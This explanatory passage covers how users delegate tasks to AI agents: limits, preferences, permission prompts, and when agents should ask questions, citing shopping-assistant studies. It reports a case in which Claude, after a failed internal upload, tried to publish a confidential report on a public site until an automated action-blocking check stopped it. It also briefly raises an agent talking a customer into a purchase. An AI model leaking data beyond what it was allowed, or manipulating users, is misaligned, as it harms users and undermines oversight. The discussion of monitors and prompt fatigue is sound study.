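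Stating both a limit and a preference is probably sensible. If a user says "Spend at most $60, and I'd rather have a pair that lasts than a bargain", the software can enforce the $60 limit and the agent can use the preference to choose among the remaining pairs. The web experiment tested one value or preference at a time and the OpenClaw study only observed users, so neither shows how much better this would work. Users also need to be able to change their minds. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 papers and open-source systems, found that few of them let users edit or withdraw permissions already granted, although most of the commercial agents it examined did.

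### Choices that no limit covers

Limits cover only what the user thought of when setting them. Anthropic describes a case from its own offices in which Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive and, when the upload failed, tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. A rule that allowed uploads would have permitted this, and few people would think to forbid that site. Telling Claude that the report was confidential would have covered both the drive and the site.

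An automated check stopped Claude. It reviews each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. The check has to interpret a broad rule in a new situation, which the shopping agents did badly with frugality. This may be easier here, because most people agree that publishing an internal report is bad, but they disagree about which headphones are a sensible purchase.

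A user could instead have the agent ask her whenever her limits don't settle what to do. But asking often enough to catch everything defeats the purpose of delegating. One participant interviewed for *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) said that if every step needed checking, "I'd rather do it myself".

People also stop reading permission prompts. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of them. In a test with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had no files of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than real users. Still, the decline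 during a session is a good reason to ask less often.

Users seem to pay attention to larger questions. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. That may only be because plans are wrong more often than single commands, most of which are routine. But a plan shows what the agent intends to prioritize, so it seems a better place to catch a misunderstood value.

### When an agent should stop and ask

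Zhou and colleagues developed a program that decides when an agent should stop so the user can check its work. Checking takes time, but an early mistake can spoil everything after it. If each step has a 90% chance of being right, ten steps will all be right only 35% of the time. The program places the checks to minimize the total time the user spends checking, finding errors and waiting for the agent to redo the work. Of 48 participants, 81% preferred these checks to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.5% less time.

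The program relies on every result being clearly right or wrong, but results that involve values often aren't. In the team's early interviews, an agent sometimes booked a hotel that cost slightly more but had better transport connections. Participants had trouble saying whether this was a mistake, because the answer depends on how the traveller weighs money against convenience, which checking for errors can't determine.

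*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes agents that ask about a user's preferences only when the answer is likely to be worth the interruption. In a simplified version, the agent should ask if

$$(1 - p)\,L > c$$

where $p$ is its confidence that it already knows what she wants, $L$ is the cost of getting it wrong and $c$ is the cost of the question. Suppose the agent is 70% sure that Sarah wants the cheapest headphones, returning the wrong pair would take her 30 minutes, and answering takes one. The expected saving is 0.3 × 30 = 9 minutes, so it should ask. If the wrong milk costs her only two minutes of annoyance, the saving is 0.6 minutes and it should just buy some.

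But she will buy milk again, and by the second carton the answer would have saved 1.2 minutes. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (2026) extends the calculation to future tasks and subtracts the risk of revealing personal information. People disagree about how often an agent should ask, and *PrefIx* (2026) treats this as another preference the agent should learn.

### Tests of agents that ask

Commercial agents already stop to ask users questions. On complex tasks, Claude Code does so more often than its users interrupt it, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. But there seem to be no published tests of whether an agent's questions during a task bring its actions closer to the user's values, and the most similar tests concern preferences.

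The most relevant study, *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026), tested five language models as shopping assistants for simulated customers. Each customer was looking for a particular item but at first knew only a few of the features that mattered to her. The assistant could talk to her for up to five turns and then recommended five items, from which she picked one. No model led more than 56% of customers to the right item in any of the three product areas. Claude Sonnet 4.6 led 94.3% of customers to the right item when it was given all their preferences at the start, but only 27.6% when it had to find them out.

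The models asked many questions, but customers could not answer some of them. A customer can state her size if asked, but she may need to see examples before she knows which style she likes, and an explanation before she has a view on a fabric. None of the models gave explanations unprompted. In a separate study, 25 people answered questions about ten features of a sweater, and each needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature. After an explanation, they could state a preference 75% of the time.

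Researchers used purchase records to infer which product features 100 simulated clothing customers needed explained. They assumed that customers needed an explanation of any feature that was rare in the catalogue or that they bought less often than its share of the catalogue would predict. By this measure, vegan and sustainable products were among the features that all 100 customers needed explained. This suggests that an agent cannot just ask "Do you care about sustainability?" and expect a useful answer, although some of those customers may have known what vegan clothing was and not wanted it.

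The simulation also cannot show whether an explanation persuades people, because each simulated customer has a fixed item in mind. Explaining a feature to her can only reveal a preference that the researchers gave her. An agent might talk a real customer into wanting sustainable cotton and buy it before she has time to reconsider.
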